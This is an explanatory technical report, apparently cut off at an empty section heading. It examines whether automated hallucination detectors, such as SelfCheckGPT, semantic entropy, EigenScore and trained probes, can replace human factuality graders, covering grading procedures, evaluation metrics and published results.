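# Can automated hallucination detectors replace human factuality graders?

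## What would a detector have to do to replace a human grader?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones. Here, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A factuality benchmark measures how often a model hallucinates, using a fixed set of questions and a procedure for grading the answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 very short questions, including one that asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Other benchmarks ask for a biography or an explanation, so a single answer may contain a dozen facts.

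*MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, calls human annotation the "gold standard" for factuality but uses labels from two OpenAI models, because human annotation would have been too slow and costly. Automated hallucination detectors cost less than human graders, and some use no outside evidence. Whether such a detector can replace a human grader depends on what the grader was doing and what the labels were for.

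### How people grade an answer

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, describe the human procedure in detail and give its price. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model replied that there is normally a fee and that the number to call is 119.

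That answer is partly right and partly wrong, so a single verdict would lose information. Software therefore split every answer into single claims, resolving pronouns and restoring missing dates so that each claim made sense by itself. A web search then returned up to ten pages per claim from a list of approved domains, mostly those of government bodies, companies, universities and newspapers. The list excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might contain a ready-made verdict. Three professional annotators each read the pages independently, marked the claim as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence as of a stated date, and copied out the deciding passage. For the ambulance fee, they found on one page that users pay nothing, which refuted the claim.

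When annotators disagreed, a verdict backed by a passage overrode "not enough information", and a majority vote decided between "supported" and "refuted". These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. Each claim took about nine minutes to label and cost about $7.50. With roughly eleven claims per answer, a full answer took about an hour and three quarters and cost about $86.

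Of the claims that the evidence settled, 21% were false. But 29% of all claims remained unsettled, even with ten pages of evidence to read. A detector that gives every claim a score has no obvious equivalent of an "unsettled" label.

Graders have to make some judgments before they look at any evidence, including how to split a text into claims. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of the smallest checkable fact, and its human and machine annotators differed substantially over how many facts a text contained. The error rate per claim therefore depends on how the text is split. It also gives every claim equal weight, though only a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected answered the question directly. A wrong answer about the ambulance fee counts the same as a wrong aside unless the graders record the difference.

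Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has had people grade chatbots that the public uses. For its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The team annotated the answers by hand and published its own benchmark answers alongside them. In its plan for the project, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promised to use the same editorial standards that it applies to public figures.

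Full Fact scored chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Factuality covers whether the claims are verifiably accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Consistency covers whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and under different wordings. On many questions the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that repeated such a mistake every day for ten weeks would deserve a high mark for consistency and a low one for factuality. Many automated detectors measure something close to Full Fact's consistency, but their users treat the result as an estimate of factuality.

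### What an automated grader may look at

Automated graders differ most in the information they are given. Many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade an answer, usually by comparing it with a reference answer that people wrote or checked in advance. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which contains the question, a "gold target" and the model's answer, and allows three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The prompt also specifies how lenient to be, so that the judge accepts "San Francisco" without "California", and "Michelle" where the surname can be taken for granted.

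The judge therefore compares two short texts and needs no knowledge of the subject, but whether they match can still be unclear. Haas and colleagues graded each answer ten times with an existing judge at a high randomness setting, then read the answers on which the grades varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The key gave 200, and a model had answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. The researchers responded by adding explicit acceptable ranges to the keys for numerical questions. People have to write an answer key only once per question, after which the judge can grade any number of models. This method doesn't work for questions that nobody has answered beforehand, and it directly measures agreement with the key, which is a guide to truth only if the key is right. Reference faithfulness is a stricter standard.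 It requires a supplied reference answer or document to support everything in the answer, so even a true detail counts against the answer if the reference leaves it out.

An evidence-based grader instead automates looking up the facts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used one called VeriScore to compare training methods meant to make models more truthful. VeriScore extracts the verifiable claims from a long answer and checks each against ten web search results. The answer's factual precision is the share of those claims that the evidence supports. This is close to the human procedure and needs no answer key, but it does need good search results and a sensible way to decide which claims count. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims irrelevant to the prompt, factual precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced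 long answers.

A reference-free detector computes a score without an answer key or a search engine. It uses the internal states of the model that gave the answer, or several answers the model gives to the same question. This makes it cheap to run and lets it score any question, including those whose answers nobody has written down. It also means that all the information in the score has to come from the model under test.

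Niwa and colleagues found that language models classified claims more accurately when given the relevant evidence. They tested six models and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the three labels; uniform random guessing scored 0.31. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 with the claim alone, and between 0.69 and 0.77 with the passage that the human annotators had based their decision on. When the models had to find the relevant content among as many as ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71, so some of them lost most of the benefit. The models were prompted to judge answers they had not written, and a detector that uses internal states might do better or worse. Still, the experiment gives some idea of how much less accurate a model is when it relies on stored knowledge instead of a passage that settles the question.

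### Labelling answers, ranking models, estimating error rates

Human labels serve at least three purposes, and replacing the human means something different for each. A developer may want to know whether a particular answer is false, to block it or send it to a reviewer. A benchmark's readers may want to know which of two models is more accurate. A company or a regulator may want to know a model's error rate.

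Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and model B gets 30 wrong. A grader that catches exactly half of each model's errors, and never flags a right answer, reports 10 errors for A and 15 for B. The ranking is correct, but both reported error rates are half the true rates. If the grader instead catches 80% of A's errors but only 50% of B's, perhaps because B's errors are stated more confidently, it reports 16 and 15, and B wrongly appears more accurate. The grader's mistakes can also cancel out. If it misses five of A's errors and flags five right answers, it reports the true error rate of 20% while mislabelling ten answers.

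A detector that does well at one grading job may be useless for another. To label individual answers, it has to be right about each one. To rank models, it can make large errors as long as they affect all the models about equally. To estimate a hallucination rate, it has to produce as many false alarms as misses, or someone has to know both error rates well enough to correct for them.

When models score close together, a small bias in the grader can change their ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall score of 62.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 61.8. These are averages over four benchmarks, whose individual scores had margins of error of roughly two to four points. A grader that favoured GPT-5 by half a point would have reversed the order.

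### Precision, recall and Cohen's kappa

For a grader that issues yes-or-no verdicts, two questions cover most of what a user needs to know. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags. (Factual precision, the S/T above, is a property of the answer being graded; precision in the present sense is a property of the grader.)

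Cheng and colleagues published both precision and recall for one of their own judges, which checks descriptions of images for contradictions with the facts. Measured against human annotators, its precision on contradictions was 63.4% and its recall 78.3%. The ratio of flagged cases to true cases equals recall divided by precision, which is about 1.24 here, so the judge flagged nearly a quarter more contradictions than the annotators did. Combined with the precision and recall for contradiction-free cases, these figures give a contradiction rate of about 35% according to the judge and 28% according to the annotators. This difference may do little harm when ranking models, but it makes the judge's figure a poor estimate of the error rate.

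A simpler measure is the share of cases on which grader and human agree, but it flatters everyone when most answers fall under the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) gives the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement. If two graders each call 90% of answers true, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time by labelling at random in those proportions. An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. If each grader had called half of the answers true, the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76.

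In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), two annotators with a fact-checking background judged whether extracted statements made sense without their context. They agreed on 87% of cases, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.255 because both answered yes in nearly every case.

Because people also disagree with each other, a detector's kappa with a human should be compared with the kappa between two humans. *FECT* (2025), a study of claims about call-centre conversations, found a kappa of just 0.28 between two annotators before they shared a guideline. A detector that had a kappa of 0.28 with one of those annotators would agree with that person about as well as the other annotator did, but this would be weak evidence for using it.

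### AUROC and calibration

Most reference-free detectors give each answer a score instead of a verdict, with higher scores for more suspect answers. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every wrong answer above every right one gets 1.

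A detector might give three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 outscore all three right answers, and the one at 0.3 outscores all but the right answer at 0.5. The wrong answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

By the standards of the field that is a good result, but nobody can act on it yet. To label an answer, someone has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags it, and the choice changes everything else:

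| Flag scores above | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Recall | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67% |

The true error rate is 50%. The middle threshold gives the same rate, but only because one miss and one false alarm cancel out. Nobody could have chosen that threshold for matching the true rate without already knowing the true rate.

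AUROC can't help choose a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. If we halve all six scores, the AUROC is still 0.89, but a threshold of 0.55 now flags nothing. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. If we instead replace each right answer with ten copies of itself, 3 of the 33 answers are wrong, so the error rate drops from 50% to 9% while the AUROC stays at 0.89. At the threshold of 0.25, precision drops from 75% to 23%, so most of the flagged answers are now correct.

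The missing property is calibration, which means that a detector's scores can be read as probabilities. Among answers that a calibrated detector scores at 0.3, for example, 30% are wrong. The average score over a set of answers then estimates the error rate, and a threshold corresponds to a known probability of error. A calibrated detector may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. One that gave all six answers a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its AUROC would be no better than guessing. Calibration on one model or subject also doesn't guarantee calibration on another, where the same score may go with a different share of errors. Checking this requires labelling some of the new answers.

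## How do detectors turn repeated answers or internal states into a score?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, each layer of the model in turn computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A temperature setting controls how random the pick is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. At 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

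A reference-free detector can use the text of one or more answers, the token probabilities, or the hidden states. Anyone with access to a chatbot can collect its text. Token probabilities are available only if the company running the model returns them. Reading hidden states requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and for a closed model such as GPT-5, only the company has those.

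### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest score measures how improbable the model's own words were. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T to a question x, it is the average negative log-probability:

perplexity score = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

One score averages the negative natural logs of an answer's token probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores (0.11 + 0.69)/2 = 0.40. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this average "perplexity". The term usually refers to the exponential of the average, but both rank answers the same way. The score can be computed from a single answer, without labels.

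An average can hide one doubtful token in a long sentence. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also tests scoring each sentence by its least probable token and by the entropy at each position, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A model is likely to put most of the probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", but many professions are about equally plausible after "John Smith is a", and whichever one the model picks is likely to be false.

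A true sentence can still be improbable because its wording is unusual. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, found that the model OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". Part of the gap comes from sentence length, which the 1/T in the formula corrects for, but the formula doesn't correct for rare words or for stock phrases that appear often in the training data.

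Length-normalised entropy averages the perplexity score over K sampled answers to the same question:

H = −(1/K) Σₖ (1/Tₖ) Σₜ log p(yₜᵏ | x, y₁ᵏ … yₜ₋₁ᵏ)

This score needs K answers, typically ten, although it looks like it is computed from one. It also counts differences in wording as uncertainty. If a model switches between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the probability is split between two phrasings and the score rises, even though the answer is the same.

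### P(True): prompting the model to grade its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, proposed a score called P(True). After the model answers a question, a short second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option A, and a low value marks the answer as suspect. The method needs access to token probabilities.

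In a second version, the prompt also lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas". For example, the model might have to judge whether "James Monroe" is the correct answer to a question about the third president of the United States, given a list that contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Adding the list improved self-grading on short-answer tasks but required generating five answers.

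Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues improved the calibration by adding up to 20 examples of questions, answers and correct verdicts to the prompt. This version uses truth labels from the answer keys of question sets but doesn't require retraining the model.

### SelfCheckGPT: checking each sentence against other samples

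A sampling-based detector asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT, which uses only text, for long answers. They tested it on short biographies and similar articles written by GPT-3. The model wrote one main passage at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. SelfCheckGPT compares every sentence of the main passage with each of the 20 samples.

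In the simplest variant, a language model reads a sample and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for sentence i is the average over the samples:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢⁿ

If the main passage gives a birth year and 14 of the 20 samples don't support it, the sentence scores 0.70. Some of those 14 may give a different year, and others may not mention the birth. Both cases count equally, so a true but rarely mentioned detail can score as badly as an invented one.

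Another variant replaces the prompt with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It computes a value z for each label, and SelfCheckGPT uses two of them:

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The score is again the average over the 20 samples. Because the formula drops the "neither" label, a sample that never mentions the birth year still contributes a number between 0 and 1. That number depends on which of the two remaining labels the NLI model rates higher, even though neither fits well.

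Manakul and colleagues also tried three other comparisons:

- **BERTScore**, a measure of similarity between sentences, finds the closest match in each sample. The detector's score is 1 minus the average similarity of those matches.
- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate model answers them once from the main passage and once from each sample, and the score reflects how often the answers differ.
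- **The n-gram variant** counts words or short word sequences in all the passages and gives a high score to a sentence whose words are rare among them. This approximates the model's token probabilities from text alone.

None of the variants uses truth labels, although Manakul and colleagues had people label sentences to test the variants. The main extra work is generating 20 more passages for each passage checked. The yes-or-no variant also needs a prompt to compare each sentence with each extra passage, or about 160 prompts for the average eight-sentence passage in their test.

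### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for confabulations, a kind of hallucination in which a model's wrong answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right mutated protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. The paper's definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception.

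The method first samples about ten answers at temperature 1 and then groups them by meaning. It compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group, and adds it to a group if the two entail each other, given the question. If no group fits, the answer starts a new one. An NLI model or a general language model makes these comparisons. The probability of a group C is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

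P(C | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in C

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x)

Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities for the sampled answers and rescale the group totals to add up to 1. A "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers, because it replaces each group's probability with the group's share of the samples.

Suppose a model answers the question about how many stars Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. Six of its ten answers mean 200, three mean 180 and one means 300. "Three per minute" and "180 an hour" belong in the same group, so there are groups of 6, 3 and 1, and the discrete version gives

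SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 or 2.30 nats. Ten answers that all mean 200 would give 0, and so would ten that all mean 180. The ten answers of 180 would be a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, even if the wording changes.

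The entropy of 0.90 applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the user saw 200, which matches the benchmark's key, or 300, which appeared only once. Farquhar and colleagues generated a separate answer at temperature 0.1 and used the entropy to predict whether that answer was wrong. SelfCheckGPT, in contrast, scores each sentence, so with the same split among samples it would give a sentence containing "300" a higher score than one containing "200".

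Grouping can separate compatible answers or combine different ones. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998, the method split the answers into two groups because the full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date. The entropy was therefore high, although no answer contradicted another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the research group, OATML, describes a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

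Comparing answers takes computation on top of what is needed to sample them. Ten identical answers need nine comparisons, but ten different ones need 45, and each comparison may have to be run in both directions. OATML estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, and suggests that about five samples are enough. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) replaces the usual entropy estimate with a Bayesian one and needs 41% fewer generations on average for the same performance.

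### Extending semantic entropy to paragraphs

Sampling a whole paragraph ten times would tell us little, because one version may cover a person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into single factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer. A claim about where someone was born might lead to "What is her birthplace?"
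3. The original model gives three new short answers to each question, with the paragraph up to that point as context.
4. The method groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes their semantic entropy.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

Including the original claim in step 4 makes the score depend on what the paragraph asserts. If the three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the groups have sizes 3 and 1 and the entropy is 0.56 nats, whereas it would be 0 without the claim. The grouping rule is also looser here, since two texts match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the method sets the entropy to its maximum.

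Farquhar and colleagues found that writing the questions was the main source of errors, since some questions did not address the main point of the claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Their 21 test biographies contained 150 claims, or about seven each. At 18 new answers per claim, one biography needs nearly 130 short answers, plus the prompts for extracting claims and writing questions.

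### EigenScore: measuring disagreement in hidden states

Chen and colleagues avoid the grouping step by comparing hidden states instead of text. Their method samples K = 10 answers and takes one vector from each, the hidden state of the answer's last token in a middle layer of the model. It then centres each vector by subtracting the average of its entries and computes a K × K matrix Σ, whose entries measure how closely each pair of vectors aligns. EigenScore is

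E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

Here det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix, α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. The determinant measures how much space the vectors span. For two answers whose centred vectors have length 1 and inner product r, the determinant equals (1 + α)² − r². Nearly parallel vectors with r = 0.99 give a score of −1.91, while perpendicular vectors with r = 0 give a score of about 0. Higher scores mean more varied answers. The method uses no truth labels, but it needs the model's weights and ten generated answers.

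Chen and colleagues also limit the top and bottom 0.2% of values in the second-to-last layer to catch errors that a model repeats. They suspect that these extreme values make the model overconfident, and that limiting them will make it vary some of the wrong answers it would otherwise repeat.

EigenScore, like semantic entropy, assigns a score to the question, not to a particular answer. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested detectors on true and false answers that benchmarks supplied for the same prompts. The sampling-based detectors drew new answers from the prompt alone and never used the supplied one, so they could not tell the true answer from the false one. None had an AUROC above 0.541. Aiersilan attributes this to the design of the test, not to a general weakness of sampling.

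That study also computed EigenScore from the final layer at a temperature of 0.7, whereas Chen and colleagues used a middle layer and a temperature of 0.5. Both choices affect how far apart the answers are, so a threshold from one study wouldn't apply to the other.

*D-Score* (2026) computes a score from a single pass through the model, without sampling answers or training a classifier. It uses the singular values of the hidden states, which indicate how many dimensions the states effectively occupy. The paper defines hallucination differently from this report, as a claim that is false or uncertain according to the model's internal knowledge, so a true claim can count as a hallucination if it is uncertain by that standard.

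### Probes trained on truth labels

Sampling methods and perplexity compute a score with a fixed formula. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples to recognize the hidden states that go with wrong answers, so its score depends on where those labels came from.

Azaria and Mitchell trained their detector on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics. For five of the topics, which supplied most of the statements, they took facts from published tables, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, and made false versions by inserting a value from another row. For the sixth, ChatGPT wrote well-known scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and the researchers removed 48 that either person questioned.

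After a language model reads a statement, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier takes the 4,096 numbers in one layer's hidden state at the last token. It passes them through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely true. The researchers trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one subject. Once trained, it doesn't need the language model to generate any extra answers.

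Azaria and Mitchell then tried the classifier on 245 sentences that the model had written, which three people labelled using web searches. The labellers judged 48.6% of the sentences true, while the classifier rated about 70% true at the default threshold of 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the human labels to choose a better threshold, which was between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on the layer. Although the classifier had been trained on thousands of labelled statements, setting the threshold still required labels for the new kind of sentence.

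A probe can also learn from the model's own right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to produce a score called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They trained the whole model along with the new output that produces the score. For trivia questions, the labels came from comparing the answers' text with an answer key.

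Farquhar and colleagues used a cheaper version for comparison. They left the model unchanged and trained a logistic regression on its final hidden state h, which is the usual form of a linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Applying the probe then takes one weighted sum per answer.

### Probes trained to predict entropy

Semantic entropy probes have the same form but learn from different labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train them to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high, not whether the answer is correct. For each training question, they generate one answer at low randomness and store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low. They choose the cut-off that minimizes variation in entropy within the two groups.

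Training the probe requires no truth labels, so any suitable set of questions will do. It takes ten sampled answers per training question, but the trained probe can score a new answer from a single hidden state. That state can come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, though the probe then predicts the entropy slightly less accurately.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether a probe followed changes in semantic entropy by giving the open model Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. With the passages, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy fell too, although its training data had contained no such passages.

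A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, so it is labeled "low" in the training data. A probe that predicted entropy perfectly would therefore use less compute than semantic entropy but miss the same errors.

### Probes that flag names and dates

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe that scores every token as the model writes it. The probe detects invented entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clearer boundaries in the text than claims do.

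Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produces the labels. It searches the web for each entity and marks it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues count the last two as hallucinations. This is broader than this report's definition, since an entity may be real but hard to find online. Under such a rule, every claim that Niwa and colleagues' annotators left unsettled would have counted as an error.

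The probe learns from Claude's labels, which contain a fair number of mistakes. One person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

For each token i, the probe computes pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b) from a hidden state near the end of the network, and an entity's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens. Training has to deal with the fact that an error may occupy only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

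loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its label y, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight wᵢ ten times higher than normal for those inside entities. The second covers entities s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe starts by learning from every token. Later, one high-scoring token is enough to flag an invented entity, but every token in a supported entity must score low.

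Applying the probe adds almost no computation to generating the answer. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. These change the model slightly, so training includes a penalty for altering its behaviour. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the token-by-token approach but replaces the linear probe with a small neural network.

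### Access, cost and labels compared

The table gives typical settings. The generation counts exclude the answer under test and any separate comparison prompts.

| Method | Access needed | Extra generations | Truth labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities | About 10 | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None, or 5 for the version with samples | None, or up to 20 examples from answer keys |
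| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 20 | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text or token probabilities | About 10 per question; 18 short answers per claim in a paragraph | None |
| EigenScore | Weights | 10 | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | Weights | None after training | None |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Weights | None | Reference tables; ChatGPT statements checked by people |
| Entity probe | Weights | None | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search |

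### What outsiders can use on a closed model

The company that runs a closed model can use every method in the table. An outside tester such as Full Fact may have only the text, which limits it to SelfCheckGPT, the discrete version of semantic entropy, and a substitute for P(True). The first two require repeated answers. Farquhar and colleagues used the substitute because GPT-4 didn't return token probabilities when they ran their experiments. They asked it ten times whether an answer was true and used the share of yes responses instead. OpenAI later made the probabilities available, so which methods testers can use can change with a company's policy.

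An outsider can also run the closed model's text through an open model. Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3 passages with token probabilities from LLaMA, an open model, but these worked noticeably worse than GPT-3's own. Probes seem to transfer better. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in other models' output. The score then comes from the hidden states of the model processing the text, and that model may lack the knowledge to recognise a more capable model's mistakes.

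SelfCheckGPT and discrete semantic entropy give their lowest scores when a closed model repeats the same false claim in every sample. Asking the model whether the claim is true could still expose the error, but only if the model answers that the claim is false despite repeatedly asserting it in the samples.

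## How closely do detector scores match human judgments of fact?

Many published accuracy figures for detectors measure agreement with other software. For example, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of question set and model, compared with 0.69 for a version of entropy that ignores meaning. GPT-4 graded the models' answers as right or wrong by comparing them with an answer key, and the researchers checked the quality of its grading by hand.

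In other tests, people labelled the text itself. Most of these tests use biographies, which annotators can check against Wikipedia, and models from 2023 or earlier wrote most of the text.

### SelfCheckGPT on GPT-3's articles

When Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT, there was no standard set of labelled hallucinations, so they made one. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and chose the subjects from the longest fifth of entries in a biography collection to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, judging 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented.

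Each detector's result is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as the threshold moves from catching a few of the target sentences to catching all of them. Random guessing scores whatever share of the data the target sentences make up. Since 73% of GPT-3's sentences were at least partly wrong, guessing scores 0.73 at finding them.

The table also gives the correlation between human and detector scores for whole articles. The human score is the average of the sentence labels, counting accurate as 0, partly wrong as 0.5 and invented as 1.

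| Method | Finding all false sentences | Finding invented sentences in partly sound articles | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 | – |
| LLaMA-30B's token probabilities | 0.754 | 0.303 | 0.413 | 0.217 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
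| SelfCheckGPT with a yes-or-no prompt | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.783 |
| The same prompt with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 0.936 | 0.653 | 0.731 | 0.859 |

The 0.934 for detecting errors makes SelfCheckGPT look best because errors were so common. It is less reliable at finding accurate sentences, since about a third of those it picks out would contain errors, averaged over all levels of recall. The 32 articles that GPT-3 invented entirely probably also raise the correlation of 0.783, because they are easy to tell from the rest.

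For the last row, Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This made almost no difference to finding false sentences in general, but it helped a lot with finding invented sentences in articles that were partly accurate. GPT-3's samples therefore contained much of the information needed to spot errors, but a single paragraph of evidence added more.

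The method also worked with less computation. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation dropped only from 0.783 to 0.765. Manakul and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare sentences with samples, after finding that weaker models of the time couldn't do it. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.745 on the same articles using Mistral 7B, a small open model, for the comparisons.

Two annotators independently labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.595 on the three original labels and 0.748 on whether a sentence was accurate or inaccurate. If those sentences had the same mix of labels as the full set, the annotators agreed on whether a sentence was accurate in about 90% of cases. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label.

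That 90% and SelfCheckGPT's 0.934 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. A detector that flagged every sentence would agree with the labels 73% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Manakul and colleagues didn't turn SelfCheckGPT's scores into verdicts, so they report no kappa between the detector and a person. Someone could calculate one from the released labels by choosing a threshold on some sentences and testing it on the rest. Until then, it's unclear whether SelfCheckGPT agrees with an annotator as well as a second annotator does.

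### Semantic entropy on single claims

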